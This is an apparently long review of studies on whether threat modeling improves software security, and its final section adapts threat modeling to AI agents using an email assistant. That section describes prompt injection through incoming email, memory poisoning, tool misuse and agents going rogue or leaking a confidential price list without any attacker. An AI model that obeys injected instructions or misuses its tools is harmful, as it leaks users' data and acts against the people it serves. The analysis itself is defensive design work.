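The staff learned a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from 19th-century military strategy. Its main idea is to find the one asset everything else depends on and work out how someone could disable it. Stevens and colleagues had time to teach only one method, and chose this one partly because it helps an organization decide which defenses matter most. Mbaka and Tuma note that people have rarely used it to analyze software.

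STRIDE starts from a diagram of a system, whereas Center of Gravity starts from what a person or organization is trying to achieve. The table shows part of the analysis by one participant, a security analyst who defended the city's workstations.

| Step | Question | The analyst's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What am I trying to achieve? | Defend workstations and respond to threats |
| Assets | What do I use to do it? | Tools that inspect network traffic, collect logs, and watch individual computers for suspicious activity |
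| Center of gravity | Which asset do the others depend on? | The software that watches individual computers |
| Critical capabilities | What does it do? | Blocks intrusions, sends alerts, runs searches, isolates infected computers |
| Critical requirements | What does it use to block intrusions? | Up-to-date descriptions of known threats; a copy of the software on each workstation |
| Critical vulnerabilities | What would stop a requirement from working? | Corrupted threat descriptions; workstations that can't run the software |
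| Threat capabilities | What could take advantage of that? | Someone who can tamper with an update |
| Threat requirements | What would they need? | Physical or remote access to the update mechanism |
| Defense plan | What can we do about it? | Check that each update is genuine before installing it |

In this method, the term "critical vulnerability" covers much more than software flaws. Four participants named their organization's reliance on personal relationships as one, because those relationships could break down when people left. Two of the four recommended putting such arrangements in writing, such as through a formal agreement with law enforcement agencies.

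Concentrating on one asset saves time but could leave gaps. In a class exercise, participants analyzed a small online shop and chose its database as the center of gravity. If the mug shop also concentrated on its database, it might never consider the agent that issues refunds. New York reduced this risk by having each participant analyze their own job. Most technicians chose a security tool or other technology as their center of gravity, while most support staff chose something like funding, policies or relationships.

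### Two hours of training and 147 mitigations

Of the 28 people who signed up, 25 finished the study. They made up 37% of the organization's 67 employees. Eighteen were technicians, such as network administrators and security engineers. Participants averaged almost 15 years of experience in IT and security, so they knew far more about their systems than the students in the laboratory experiments did.

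The participants first took a one-hour class. The instructor demonstrated the method on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, whose center of gravity is the Death Star and whose critical vulnerability is an exhaust port. The class then analyzed the online shop. Later, each participant spent up to an hour, and 37 minutes on average, applying the method to their own job. An interviewer repeated their answers back to them but added no ideas.

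The participants' defense plans contained 147 mitigations. By their own assessment, 33% were new, 31% would improve existing measures, and 36% were already in place. Stevens and colleagues call the 147 "unique," but 25 plans with an average of 5.9 mitigations each would contain about 147 in total, so the figure seems to include repeats. Seven people recommended multi-factor login (asking for a second proof of identity besides a password), for example. The number of different ideas was probably a good deal smaller.

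Two of the organization's senior leaders, who had also learned the method, judged the plans without knowing who wrote them. They rated 24 of the 25 plans at least "somewhat likely" to counter the threats they addressed, and 16 of those higher than "somewhat likely." They also considered 16 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. One plan that lacked enough detail included items such as "Better change control." As a check, the researchers had included a fictitious participant's answers, which the leaders rejected.

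These ratings resemble precision more than recall. Nobody made a list of threats that participants should have found, so we don't know how many they missed.

After 30 days, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their mitigations, and 20 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. Of the five who didn't use the ideas daily, four were too busy with urgent tasks. Stevens and colleagues don't report how many of the new or improved mitigations the organization carried out, so we can't calculate the share it acted on (*f* in the earlier formula).

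Participants also rated their own ability to mitigate threats 26% higher, on average, than before the class. Of four such ratings, only this one was still significantly higher after 30 days, and only barely (p = 0.049). With four ratings, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck can be almost 20%.

What participants did with their plans may matter more. Within a week of their sessions, six of them turned a wall of the main meeting room into an "urgent priorities" board for the problems they had found, with two-week rounds of work. Leaders later moved the board into project management software. Shostack had seen something similar at Microsoft, where threats got more attention once teams recorded them as bugs.

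### Where the 120-day results came from

Over the following months, the organization began work on eight kinds of control based on the plans. Stevens and colleagues obtained 120 days of data on three of them:

| What participants recommended | What the organization did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Watch parts of the network with little monitoring | Installed 1,331 sensors | Staff confirmed 541 intrusion attempts |
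| Require multi-factor login | Introduced it for 80 accounts | It stopped attacks on five privileged accounts |
| Pay outsiders to look for flaws | Ran a 24-hour bug bounty | Researchers found three flaws in a public web server |

The 541 intrusion attempts are the most impressive number but probably the weakest evidence. The sensors that recorded them were copies of software that monitors individual computers, installed on machines nobody had monitored before, so there is no earlier count to compare with. The count also depends on how many sensors the organization installed. The sensors recorded an average of about 0.4 attempts each, so twice as many sensors on similar machines would probably have recorded about twice as many attempts without any additional threat modeling.

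It is also unclear how much harm the sensors prevented. Stevens and colleagues write in their summary that the new defenses blocked all 541 attempts, but in their detailed account they write that staff verified and responded to them. The engineer in charge of the sensors believed every attempt could have led to a successful attack or an outage. The organization rated 194 of them (36%) as critical or high severity. Responding was surely useful, but other defenses might have stopped some of the attempts.

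The login result is more convincing. The organization recorded 3,749 failed logins and attributed 3,731 to employees who had forgotten their passwords. The other 18 included attempts from a foreign country to take over seven privileged accounts. The system locked two of these accounts after wrong passwords. On the other five, the attackers failed at the second proof of identity. That step normally comes after a correct password, so they probably had the passwords and would have gotten in if they had tried a few months earlier. Five is a small number, but each case clearly connects a recommendation, a control and a failed attack.

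The bug bounty is the only one of the three that concerns flaws in software. Two participants had concluded that automated scanners miss complicated flaws, and one of them recommended paying outsiders to search. Seventeen researchers took part and found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in a server that was already in use, and the organization fixed them. Threat modeling led to the search, but the outside researchers found the flaws. The city then approved its first permanent bug bounty.

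For the other five controls, Stevens and colleagues describe what the organization did but give no measured results. The organization began requiring a second person to review changes to access rules, checking vendors' updates before installing them, and testing its backup servers. Its work on physical access and on old systems, some 50 years old, still depended on discussions with outside partners.

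### Whether it would have happened anyway

Stevens and colleagues credit threat modeling for two main reasons. First, they counted only events recorded by defenses that participants had proposed while using the method, and the organization had put those defenses in "blind spots" where it previously had none. Second, the organization had lacked these defenses even though it was following the applicable rules. Many of the recommendations were as ordinary as multi-factor login, and they consider this an important finding in itself.

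The second reason is a good one. Before the class, 13 of the 25 participants weren't sure which security programs or policies applied to their work, and others complained that assessments were too infrequent. Threat modeling prompted several useful controls that compliance had not.

But even when an idea came from threat modeling, people might have had it anyway. The study had no comparison group to test this, because Stevens and colleagues could not run a controlled experiment in a working security organization. Twenty-five experienced people had two hours to think about what was wrong with their defenses, and their leaders were willing to act on the answers. The group might have recommended multi-factor login in any meeting like that. Thirteen participants said the method had not shown them anything new, and seven of those described it as a reorganized version of ideas they already used.

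An endnote in the paper mentions another possible cause. Midway through the study, the city's cybersecurity division became part of the newly created Cyber Command. Cyber Command was responsible for the whole city's defenses and might well have expanded monitoring and tightened logins even without threat modeling.

Stevens and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- They tested one method, so another might have worked as well or better.
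- The two leaders who judged the plans were not independent of the organization.
- Participants were volunteers, who may have been more interested than their colleagues, and may have wanted to please the researchers.
- Something about this organization may have made it unusually well suited to threat modeling.

To reduce the third problem, the researchers used anonymous surveys, stayed away for 30 days before the follow-up, and collected records of what the organization actually did.

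A small experiment could have addressed the largest uncertainty, which is how much the method adds to simply giving experienced staff time to think. Half of the participants could have used Center of Gravity while the other half spent the same two hours listing improvements however they liked. Leaders would then have rated all the proposals without knowing which group they came from. If the method added little, the two hours could still be worth it, since the class and individual sessions together took only about 50 hours of staff time, not counting the work of installing anything.

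The New York study provides mostly indirect evidence on whether threat modeling reduces vulnerabilities. It shows that an organization can act quickly on what its staff find, and that some of the resulting controls work. However, the participants were defending existing systems, and most of the measured results are attacks that the organization detected or stopped. These results don't show whether a team that threat models its own product will write software with fewer flaws.

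### Workshops with software developers

Studies of development teams address that question more directly, but they have mostly measured changes in how people work. *Incorporating Software Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022) tested three workshops with 88 developers in eight organizations. The workshops took about five hours in total and didn't require a security expert.

In the first workshop, developers played a game in which they chose among security improvements with different costs and then learned which attacks got through. Stopping every attack is almost impossible, so players learn that someone has to decide which threats matter most. In the second, they answered the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" for their own project. Everyone then voted with colored dots for the most likely and most damaging threats. The third workshop was about persuading product managers,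 who decide what a team works on. Developers practiced presenting security improvements as benefits instead of warning that something terrible would happen.

Two researchers compared interviews from before the workshops with interviews about three months later. They rated each group's use of threat assessment from 0 (nobody mentioned it) to 4 (the group did it in every new project). Six of the eight groups had not been assessing threats beforehand. Four of those six started, including one that made it part of all its projects.

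Who led the workshops seemed to matter a lot. The four groups led by their line managers rose by an average of 3 levels, while the two led by developers rose by half a level. Weir and colleagues suggest that managers may be better trained at leading discussions or have more power to introduce new practices. With so few groups, other differences between the organizations could also explain the gap. Teams with little security experience gained the most, as expected, since teams that already assess threats have less room to improve on this scale.

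Some changes may have reached products. A small surveying company listed security improvements and made them when new clients required them. But participants reported the ratings and examples themselves. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't judge whether the developers' threat lists were accurate or complete, and that they have no evidence the products became more appropriately secure.

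*A Passion for Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2021) assessed twelve aspects of security practice in trials of the same workshops and also found notable improvements. This adds detail but isn't independent confirmation. An earlier field study, *Interventions for long term software security*, tested six hours of workshops over three months in three organizations. Interviews a year later suggested that the improvement had lasted. This is encouraging because enthusiasm after a workshop can fade quickly, but the interviews didn't measure flaws.

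### Threats that nobody followed up

STRIDE was harder to introduce at a company in Norway, Poland and Finland that makes software for ticketing, travel planning and managing vehicle fleets. Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues observed eight sessions with five teams that had never done threat modeling (*Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects*, 2018). They also met regularly for six months with each team's "security champion," a developer with an extra interest in security.

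Cruzes and colleagues recorded 21 difficulties, several about time. Some teams spent more than ten hours drawing their data flow diagrams. Each team then held two or three meetings of one or two hours, which covered much less of the diagrams than the researchers had expected. The products were already in maintenance, and developers weren't sure the old code worked the way their diagrams showed. A team could therefore analyze its diagram correctly and still miss a flaw in the product.

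The later steps went worse. The sessions produced lists of vague concerns, and the researchers sometimes had to ask the security champions many times to write them up as specific risks. Developers didn't know when they would have time to deal with threats to parts of the product they considered finished. Finding few threats in one team's good design could also give people a false sense of security.

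Cruzes and colleagues didn't measure whether the software became more secure or count how many threats the teams dealt with. Their observations suggest that the teams dealt with only a small share of the threats, at least at first. But the teams were new to threat modeling, and the company saw enough benefit to continue.

*Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, 2021) combines observations of five teams, interviews with eight people at four organizations, a survey of 45 students, and interviews with seven more teams. The five observed teams may be the same ones as in the 2018 study. The paper describes how teams use diagrams and STRIDE and recommends ways to make threat modeling more useful. Observations and interviews are well suited to finding problems in how teams do threat modeling, but they can't establish whether solving those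 problems reduces vulnerabilities.

A well-written process isn't enough either. Beozzo describes a company that introduced one in 2019, but problems with scale, governance and knowledge kept most of its teams from adopting it.

### Specific flaws got fixed

A study of penetration testing, rather than threat modeling, suggests why some findings lead to action. *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) followed a 37-person development team at a major software vendor for a year. Consultants spent two months attacking the team's product and entered 56 vulnerabilities in its issue tracker, 24 of them critical. A month after delivering the results, they gave a three-day security workshop.

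The team fixed 4% of the vulnerabilities before the workshop, about 77% in the two months after it, and eventually almost all of them. The workshop may have motivated people, or the timing may have depended on the product's release schedule. Managers also wanted to get the "number down," which gave developers a reason to spend time on the fixes.

The threats at the ticketing company often remained vague, while each of these flaws was recorded as a specific problem in a system developers already used to organize their work. A demonstrated flaw is also harder to dismiss than one that might exist. The two companies differed in other ways, but New York's priorities board also supports this explanation. A threat modeling team could do something similar by ending each session with a few specific tasks and assigning each one to a person.

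Even so, the vendor's team hardly changed how it developed software. One group added a few general security reminders to its checklist, and developers interviewed six to ten months after the workshop could not name any major changes in their work. They said managers gave them no extra time for security and would not have noticed if they had ignored it. Fixing 56 flaws made the current product safer, but the team had done little to avoid creating similar flaws in the next version.

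## When threat modeling becomes paperwork

The software vendor's developers fixed almost all of the flaws the consultants had found, then went back to working as before. A company can require a practice like threat modeling to make it last, but its managers will have little way to tell whether anyone thought carefully while writing a threat model. They can easily check only that the team produced one.

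### How an analysis turns into a form

Suppose the mug shop's managers require the team to submit a threat model and resolve every threat in it before releasing a new version of the website. The team lists 20 threats but has time to fix only 8. The other 12 delay the release and lead to an awkward meeting. For the next version, the team lists only threats it knows it can fix.

The team can now truthfully say that it resolves 100% of its listed threats, up from 40%, but it still fixes 8 threats per release, and nobody can look up the other 12 anymore. In the earlier formula, *f* went up only because *r* went down.

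A threat model can also stop affecting the product, or stop describing it accurately, without any such pressure. If only the payment provider can fix a problem and nobody at the shop is responsible for asking it to, the threat stays on the list from one release to the next. If the form requires a diagram but not a current one, the team may attach last year's, which doesn't show the refund agent.

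### Seven Dutch organizations

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security practitioners for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024). The practitioners worked at seven organizations, each with thousands of employees, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. The Dutch National Cyber Security Center sponsored the study and supplied the contacts.

Most of these organizations did not ensure that anyone acted on the results of a threat modeling session. The development team was usually responsible for following up, so the outcome depended on the team and its product owner, who sets its priorities. One participant's product owner didn't find the results "exciting enough right now." The security team pursued only some of the most severe issues. Managers rarely attended the sessions, and the reports they received afterwards were hard to interpret without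 the context.

Participants didn't think the developers were indifferent to security, but the developers had too many other things to do. Some fixes also depended on an outside hosting company or another team. One participant saw a risk that each team would assume another was handling the problem.

Nearly everyone agreed that a threat model needs regular updates, but teams seldom revisited theirs. Security teams were busy with a backlog of high-risk applications already in use, where design problems are much harder to fix. The architectural documents teams needed for their diagrams were often missing or out of date, so sessions started with people working out what the system currently looked like.

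The organizations rarely required threat modeling, except for some sensitive or important applications. Most participants wanted developers to choose it because they found it useful, and feared that a requirement would turn it into box-ticking. One predicted that under compliance rules people would "just not write stuff down anymore," which is what the mug shop's team did. Another described people who just wanted a list with everything ticked off.

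These fears are plausible, but mandates were rare, so the fears are mostly predictions by people who preferred persuasion. Participants had, however, seen the weak follow-up themselves, in organizations where threat modeling was largely voluntary. So a threat model can end up as an unread document even if nobody required it.

Many participants cared more about the session than about the document. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a longer report on the same interviews, concludes that practitioners value threat modeling for raising developers' awareness of security, perhaps even more than for uncovering threats. If awareness is the main goal, it matters less if the report is forgotten. But awareness is harder to verify than a list of fixes, so it becomes easy to call any session a success.

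The practitioners knew they had little proof that threat modeling improves security. One called the belief "an article of faith" and joked about belonging to "the threat modeling church." They did mention some concrete successes, including a case where they believed threat modeling during a purchase had later prevented a ransomware attack. One participant suggested comparing the threat model with the results of a later penetration test to see what the model missed. Penetration tests were already common in these organizations and tended to turn up issues that teams had left unresolved, so the comparison would take little extra work.

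The sample probably makes threat modeling look better than it is. Most interviewees actively promoted it, and the study included no organization that had tried it and abandoned it. Their complaints are therefore more credible than their praise, since advocates have little reason to exaggerate how often their own work has no effect. Seven organizations are too few to estimate how common any of these problems are, and Verreydt and colleagues deliberately avoided giving percentages.

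### Open-source developers, who can skip it

In open-source projects, almost nobody can require threat modeling. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical, and also very hard*. Almost all considered threats informally, whenever one seemed relevant. Some kept an attacker's point of view in mind while programming, and others relied on threats they already knew. Only a few regularly used a structured method such as STRIDE.

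Their main reasons were time and motivation. Many contributors are volunteers, and project leaders worried that extra procedures would drive them away. Several developers also disliked maintaining documents. One said that a written threat model was "prone to rotting" as the code changed. Another was discouraged by the thought of maintaining a huge text that no tool could enforce and that colleagues might never read.

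These developers mostly avoided paperwork, but doing so had drawbacks. About half mainly recorded threats in their project's issue tracker, where a reader can find individual problems but not the overall reasoning. Some kept their notes private, in one case only on a personal hard drive. A newcomer to such a project can't see which dangers the original developers considered, and may add a feature that breaks one of their assumptions.

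More than half of the participants had also worked on at least one project where they did no threat modeling, even informally. Kaur and colleagues looked for people working on security-related software and excluded anyone who never thought about threats, so the share among all open-source developers is probably higher. The best argument for mandates is that many teams will do nothing if they are free to choose, and a half-hearted threat model may be better than none. Even among companies that pay for an assessment of their security programs, only about a third have a defined process for this kind of analysis.

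The counterargument is that a half-hearted threat model can be worse than none if people trust it. One developer had seen people "fool themselves into thinking they're secure" because they had checked every box in a framework. Cruzes and colleagues had a similar worry about the teams at the ticketing company.

Kaur and colleagues also roughly compared vulnerability counts in 32 of the participants' projects, using the same Scorecard tool as the studies of open-source packages. The three projects with more structured threat modeling had 0, 2 and 95 vulnerabilities. Most of the others had none or one, but some had more than 30. They found no clear relationship and cautioned that the projects differed too much in size and purpose to draw conclusions. As in the 2025 study of npm packages, the counts partly measure maintenance.

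As a compromise, the security team of one large company-backed project did a structured analysis with outside auditors and condensed the results into a checklist that every developer uses during code review. When someone reports a vulnerability, the team often considers whether to update the checklist. The checklist is still a form, but actual flaws influence its contents, and only a few specialists have to do the demanding analysis.

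### Medical devices, where regulators require it

Regulators require makers of medical devices that contain software to do threat modeling, but they don't prescribe a method. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) asked 12 security experts from this field to think aloud while analyzing devices that were realistic but invented. Each expert analyzed two of three devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer).

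If the requirement had reduced threat modeling to a routine, the experts might have worked through each device in a fixed order. Few did:

| How the expert moved through the device | Reviews (of 24) |
|---|---|
| No fixed order, or a mixture of approaches | 11 |
| By use, such as performing an operation or installing an update | 6 |
| One component after another | 6 |
| One pair of communicating components after another | 1 |

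The experts drew on their own experience, returned to earlier parts of a device when they had a new idea, and sometimes proposed a mitigation before naming any threat. One of them preferred this approach because formal threat modeling ruled out ideas that seemed worth pursuing.

So these experts can still think through threats after years of regulation, at least in half an hour of free analysis. But the exercise left out the pressures that might turn threat modeling into paperwork, such as a report to submit, a launch date or a manager hoping for a short list. What their companies send to a regulator may be quite different.

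A weakness of the experts' informal approach was that none of them checked the finished threat model for gaps, which is part of asking "Did we do a good job?" They did consider which remaining risks to pass on to someone else, such as the hospital, and which mitigations mattered most for patients' safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to analyze whether a single attack could harm many patients, but only two experts mentioned this possibility, and a form with a line for it would have reminded the other ten.

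Handing over the results was difficult here too. Device makers have established procedures for managing safety risks. Half of the experts said these procedures should include security analysis, but they knew of no good way to include it. One expert used a spreadsheet to estimate a threat's safety impact without fully understanding how the safety analysis worked. A threat can therefore appear in the security team's document but have little influence on the most important decisions.

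There is some evidence that the quality of a threat model matters. Thompson and colleagues cite a classroom study by Fulton and colleagues in which 14 student teams built a secure hub for connected devices. Teams with more thorough designs and threat models tended to have fewer vulnerabilities in their code. This is one of the few studies to link threat modeling to the number of flaws in a finished program. However, 14 teams is a small sample, and students who plan carefully may also program carefully.

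### What regulators ask for

Under the FDA's 2023 guidance, which Thompson and colleagues quote, a manufacturer doing threat modeling identifies security objectives, risks and vulnerabilities across the whole device system, then defines countermeasures to prevent, limit, monitor or respond to threats for as long as the device is in use. The FDA also asks for test evidence that the countermeasures work against the threats in the model. This evidence addresses *e*, the last step in the earlier formula, which a document alone can't establish.

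The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. It requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, which is close to threat modeling. Manufacturers must document the assessment, update it as needed, and take it into account from planning through maintenance. The Act also requires regular security tests and forbids manufacturers from putting products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market.

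Both sets of rules therefore require more than a document. But neither requires a manufacturer to show that its threat modeling or risk assessment reduced the number of vulnerabilities, which would be very hard for a single company to prove.

A regulator can find out more easily because it can collect threat models from many companies. The FDA could check how many of the vulnerabilities reported after a device's approval were threats the manufacturer had listed. It could also check whether devices with more thorough threat models have fewer design flaws, adjusting for complexity and how hard people have searched. Researchers can't do either if developers don't write their threat models down.

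The other main argument for mandates is that people outside the team can review a written threat model. The position paper *Publish your TM* argues for making threat models public because they summarize a product's security properties well. A written model is also useful inside a company. Dutch practitioners said that already having one made penetration tests easier to prepare.

### Reminders and checklists

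Much of the disagreement about mandates depends on whether a form helps the person who fills it in, and an experiment on code review gives a partial answer. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

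The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. The other two received the same message plus a checklist. The third group's was a general list of 22 questions, and the fourth group's was a tailored list of 7, all relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the outdated method | Average |
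|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% | 54% |
| The same, plus general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| The same, plus tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% | 57% |

The reminder helped a lot, and the checklists added little or nothing. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers given any of the security instructions were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds (the number who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't). The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

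The result for checklists is less certain than the one for the reminder. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have found no significant effect even if the tailored checklist improved detection by 10 or 15 percentage points. Still, reviewers with that checklist missed 43% of the planted flaws, even though it was short and covered both flaws, and the researchers' software warned people who tried to finish without answering every question.

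Reviewers' explanations suggest why. Some ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others considered the right question but answered it wrongly because they didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. Requiring people to answer a question doesn't give them the knowledge to answer it well.

Other research is more favorable to checklists. Braz and colleagues cite a study by Smarjov of a security checklist that developers used while writing code. Outside researchers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers had not followed the checklist. The study measured an outcome in real software, but the developers who followed the checklist may have been more careful in general. A checklist may also help more during programming, when a developer can still choose a safer approach, than during review.

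Reminders seem to help programmers too. In an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, 40 computer science students wrote code for storing passwords. Twelve of the 20 students whose instructions mentioned security stored the passwords securely, and none of the other 20 did.

These experiments didn't test threat modeling, but they bear on how much it adds to simply asking people to think about security, which the New York study left open. If a one-sentence reminder can more than quadruple detection in code review, some of the benefit of a threat modeling session may come from reminding people about security, whatever method they use. Then even a fairly mechanical mandate could help. But the effect might fade. The reviewers saw the reminder once, in an unfamiliar task, and a developer who sees the same sentence before every release may stop noticing it.

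### Mistakes in the standards

A company can also complete every item on the list correctly and remain insecure because the list is wrong. Stevens, who led the New York study, examined this problem with Dykstra and other colleagues in *Compliance Cautions* (2020). They read three US security standards line by line, asking what could go wrong in an organization that followed them to the letter. The standards cover federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid.

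The researchers identified 148 security concerns. Some of the rules would expose sensitive data. Others left out necessary steps, allowed several interpretations, or set requirements that nobody could enforce as written. Four experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the concerns. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. The researchers had prioritized the most serious concerns when choosing the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the rest.

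All four experts had seen auditors read the standards this literally, as checklists, even though the people who write such guidelines often say that they aren't checklists. Companies have strong reasons to do the same. One energy company was fined $10 million for breaking the rules, and one of the organizations in the study assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone. According to earlier research that the paper cites, many organizations do the required work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one.

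Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence of security. Auditors certified in September 2013 that the retailer Target met the card payment standard, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The standards may still have prevented many more breaches than they allowed, since Stevens and colleagues looked only for problems and didn't compare compliant organizations with others.

Errors in a standard also take a long time to fix. The researchers found no clear process for reporting them, and by publication their work had led to one change in the card payment standard. A threat model can help in the meantime because it starts from the company's own system and can include dangers the standard overlooks. The staff in New York found several such gaps while following all the applicable rules. They might have found fewer if they had done their threat modeling by answering questions taken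 from those rules.

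## How threat modeling methods have been adapted for AI agents

Since early 2025, several groups have argued that STRIDE and similar methods miss too much when a system contains an AI agent, and have published extensions or replacements. To show what these add, this section uses the example of an assistant that reads a person's email, searches the company's files and can send messages.

### Plain STRIDE on an email assistant

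The data flow diagram has three external entities: the user, the company's file service, and the correspondents, meaning anyone who can send the user an email. The assistant is one process, and the memory where it keeps notes between sessions is a data store. Data flows both ways between the assistant and each of the other four elements, which makes eight flows. A trust boundary separates the correspondents from everything else.

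These happen to be the same numbers as for the mug shop's website, so STRIDE again gives 39 combinations to consider. Nothing in the shape of the diagram shows that the process in the middle contains a language model. A team might list these threats:

| Element | Type | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondents | Spoofing | A stranger writes as the user's manager | Verify senders' addresses |
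| Incoming email | Tampering | Someone alters an email on its way | Encrypt and sign emails |
| Assistant | Repudiation | Nobody can tell whether the user or the assistant decided to send a message | Log every request and action |
| Memory | Information disclosure | Another employee reads the notes | Give each user a separate memory |
| Assistant | Denial of service | Thousands of long emails use up its budget | Limit how much it reads |
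| Assistant | Elevation of privilege | A correspondent gains the user's access to files | ? |

The last row is the most important, and a team could easily leave it unfinished. In an ordinary program, an outsider usually gains extra privileges through a coding mistake, which the team can find and fix. With the assistant, a prompt injection may be enough, even if the code has no such mistake. STRIDE has a category for this threat, but the team must already know about prompt injection to list it there.

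The row on tampering could even mislead the team. The malicious email arrived unaltered, from a genuine address and over an encrypted connection, so the mitigations in the first two rows would work and the attack would still succeed.

### What the diagram leaves out

In a conventional diagram, an arrow labeled "emails" represents data for the program to process, but an agent may also treat that data as commands. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, attributes the manipulation of agents' goals to this lack of separation between data and instructions. Four flows enter the email assistant: the user's request, incoming emails, files, and notes from memory. Only the user's request is supposed to carry instructions, but any of the four can. The trust boundary around the correspondents is therefore misplaced, or at least insufficient, because an outsider may also have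 written one of the files.

The diagram also leaves out the order of events. A programmer normally fixes the order of steps in advance, but an agent's model chooses each step while it is running. The arrows therefore show only what the assistant could do. Searching the files and sending a message are each harmless alone, but searching the files and then sending the results to the wrong person is a data leak. OWASP warns that agents can combine tools in unexpected ways that get around the controls on each one.

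Memory can delay the effect of an attack. Microsoft explains in its guidance on memory poisoning that someone who plants instructions or false facts in an assistant's memory gains lasting influence over later interactions. An email that the assistant reads on Monday could affect a message it sends on Friday, even if the user has since deleted the email. On the diagram this looks like tampering with a data store, but the assistant wrote the stored note itself and had full permission to do so. A team could show the problem by drawing the two sessions separately or by labeling each stored note with its source.

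The tools also act with real permissions, usually the user's. This creates a confused deputy, a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Correspondents can reach the files through the assistant, even though the diagram has no arrow from them to the file service. Four flows enter the assistant and four leave it, so there are 16 routes by which an input could affect an output. A team that examines the eight flows one at a time may never consider the route from an incoming email to a file search.

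Finally, an agent can do harm when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to clear a backlog of email, and it sends a customer a confidential price list because that answers the customer's question. The question "What can go wrong?" is broad enough to cover this, but STRIDE's six threat types mostly describe what an attacker does, so the team needs to ask separately what would happen if the assistant made a bad decision.

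### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's guide, now in version 1.1, describes 17 threats to agents and sorts them by six questions. It deliberately avoids a formal methodology, on the grounds that these can put off newcomers. For the email assistant, the questions work like this:

| Question about the agent | Email assistant | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | Yes | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behavior; actions nobody can trace |
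| Does it rely on memory? | Yes | Poisoned memory; false information that builds on itself |
| Does it act through tools? | Yes | Misused tools; excessive privileges; overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools; compromised suppliers |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Yes | Impersonation |
| Does it need people to take part? | Yes | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users |
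| Do several agents interact? | No | Poisoned communication; rogue agents; people exploiting trust between agents |

Only the last answer is no, so 14 of the 17 threats remain. A team using plain STRIDE could easily miss some of them. For example, a malicious email might lead the assistant to give the user an attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. The assistant only answers a question, and the user then makes the payment.

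OWASP also works through its own example, a workplace assistant with access to email, files and a calendar. It lists 11 threats, but the examples for eight of them all start with a prompt injection. These eight are closer to one cause with eight consequences than to eight separate dangers. Listing the consequences is still useful because the team will have to limit the damage from each. But a team that measures its thoroughness by counting threats would overestimate it.

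OWASP defines misaligned behavior as something that can arise "without direct malicious input," yet its illustration for the workplace assistant again begins with an attacker's injection. The example that a team building an email assistant would be most likely to copy therefore omits the case with no attacker, which STRIDE handles worst.

For teams that want something shorter, OWASP also has a top 10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced the final version in December 2025, and it was still the current edition in late November 2026. The right-hand column applies it to the email assistant:

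| Entry | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An email changes the task from summarizing messages to forwarding them |
| 2. Tool misuse | The assistant uses its permission to send messages to leak a file |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | It searches files that the person asking isn't allowed to open |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool contains hidden instructions |
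| 5. Unexpected code execution | It runs a program from an attachment, if it can run code at all |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier affects later answers |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Nothing, unless the company adds more agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | Other systems act automatically on its mistaken message |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The user approves a payment because the assistant calls it safe |
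| 10. Rogue agents | It starts to pursue something other than its purpose |

The list is expert opinion informed by incidents. OWASP says more than 100 people contributed, and a review board included specialists from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) adds that banks, technology companies and government agencies took part in a public consultation. The announcement names real incidents for six of the ten entries. That is good evidence that those six can happen, but it doesn't show how often they do, or whether a team that covers all ten has covered most of its risk. The entries also overlap, since one malicious email could involve the first, second, third and sixth.

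### Microsoft's taxonomy and a year of attacks

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, has produced a similar catalog. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced the first version, which separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones that become more likely or more serious in agents. Microsoft recommended using the taxonomy to supplement the threat modeling already in its Security Development Lifecycle. The whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, includes a case study of a memory poisoning attack on an email assistant.

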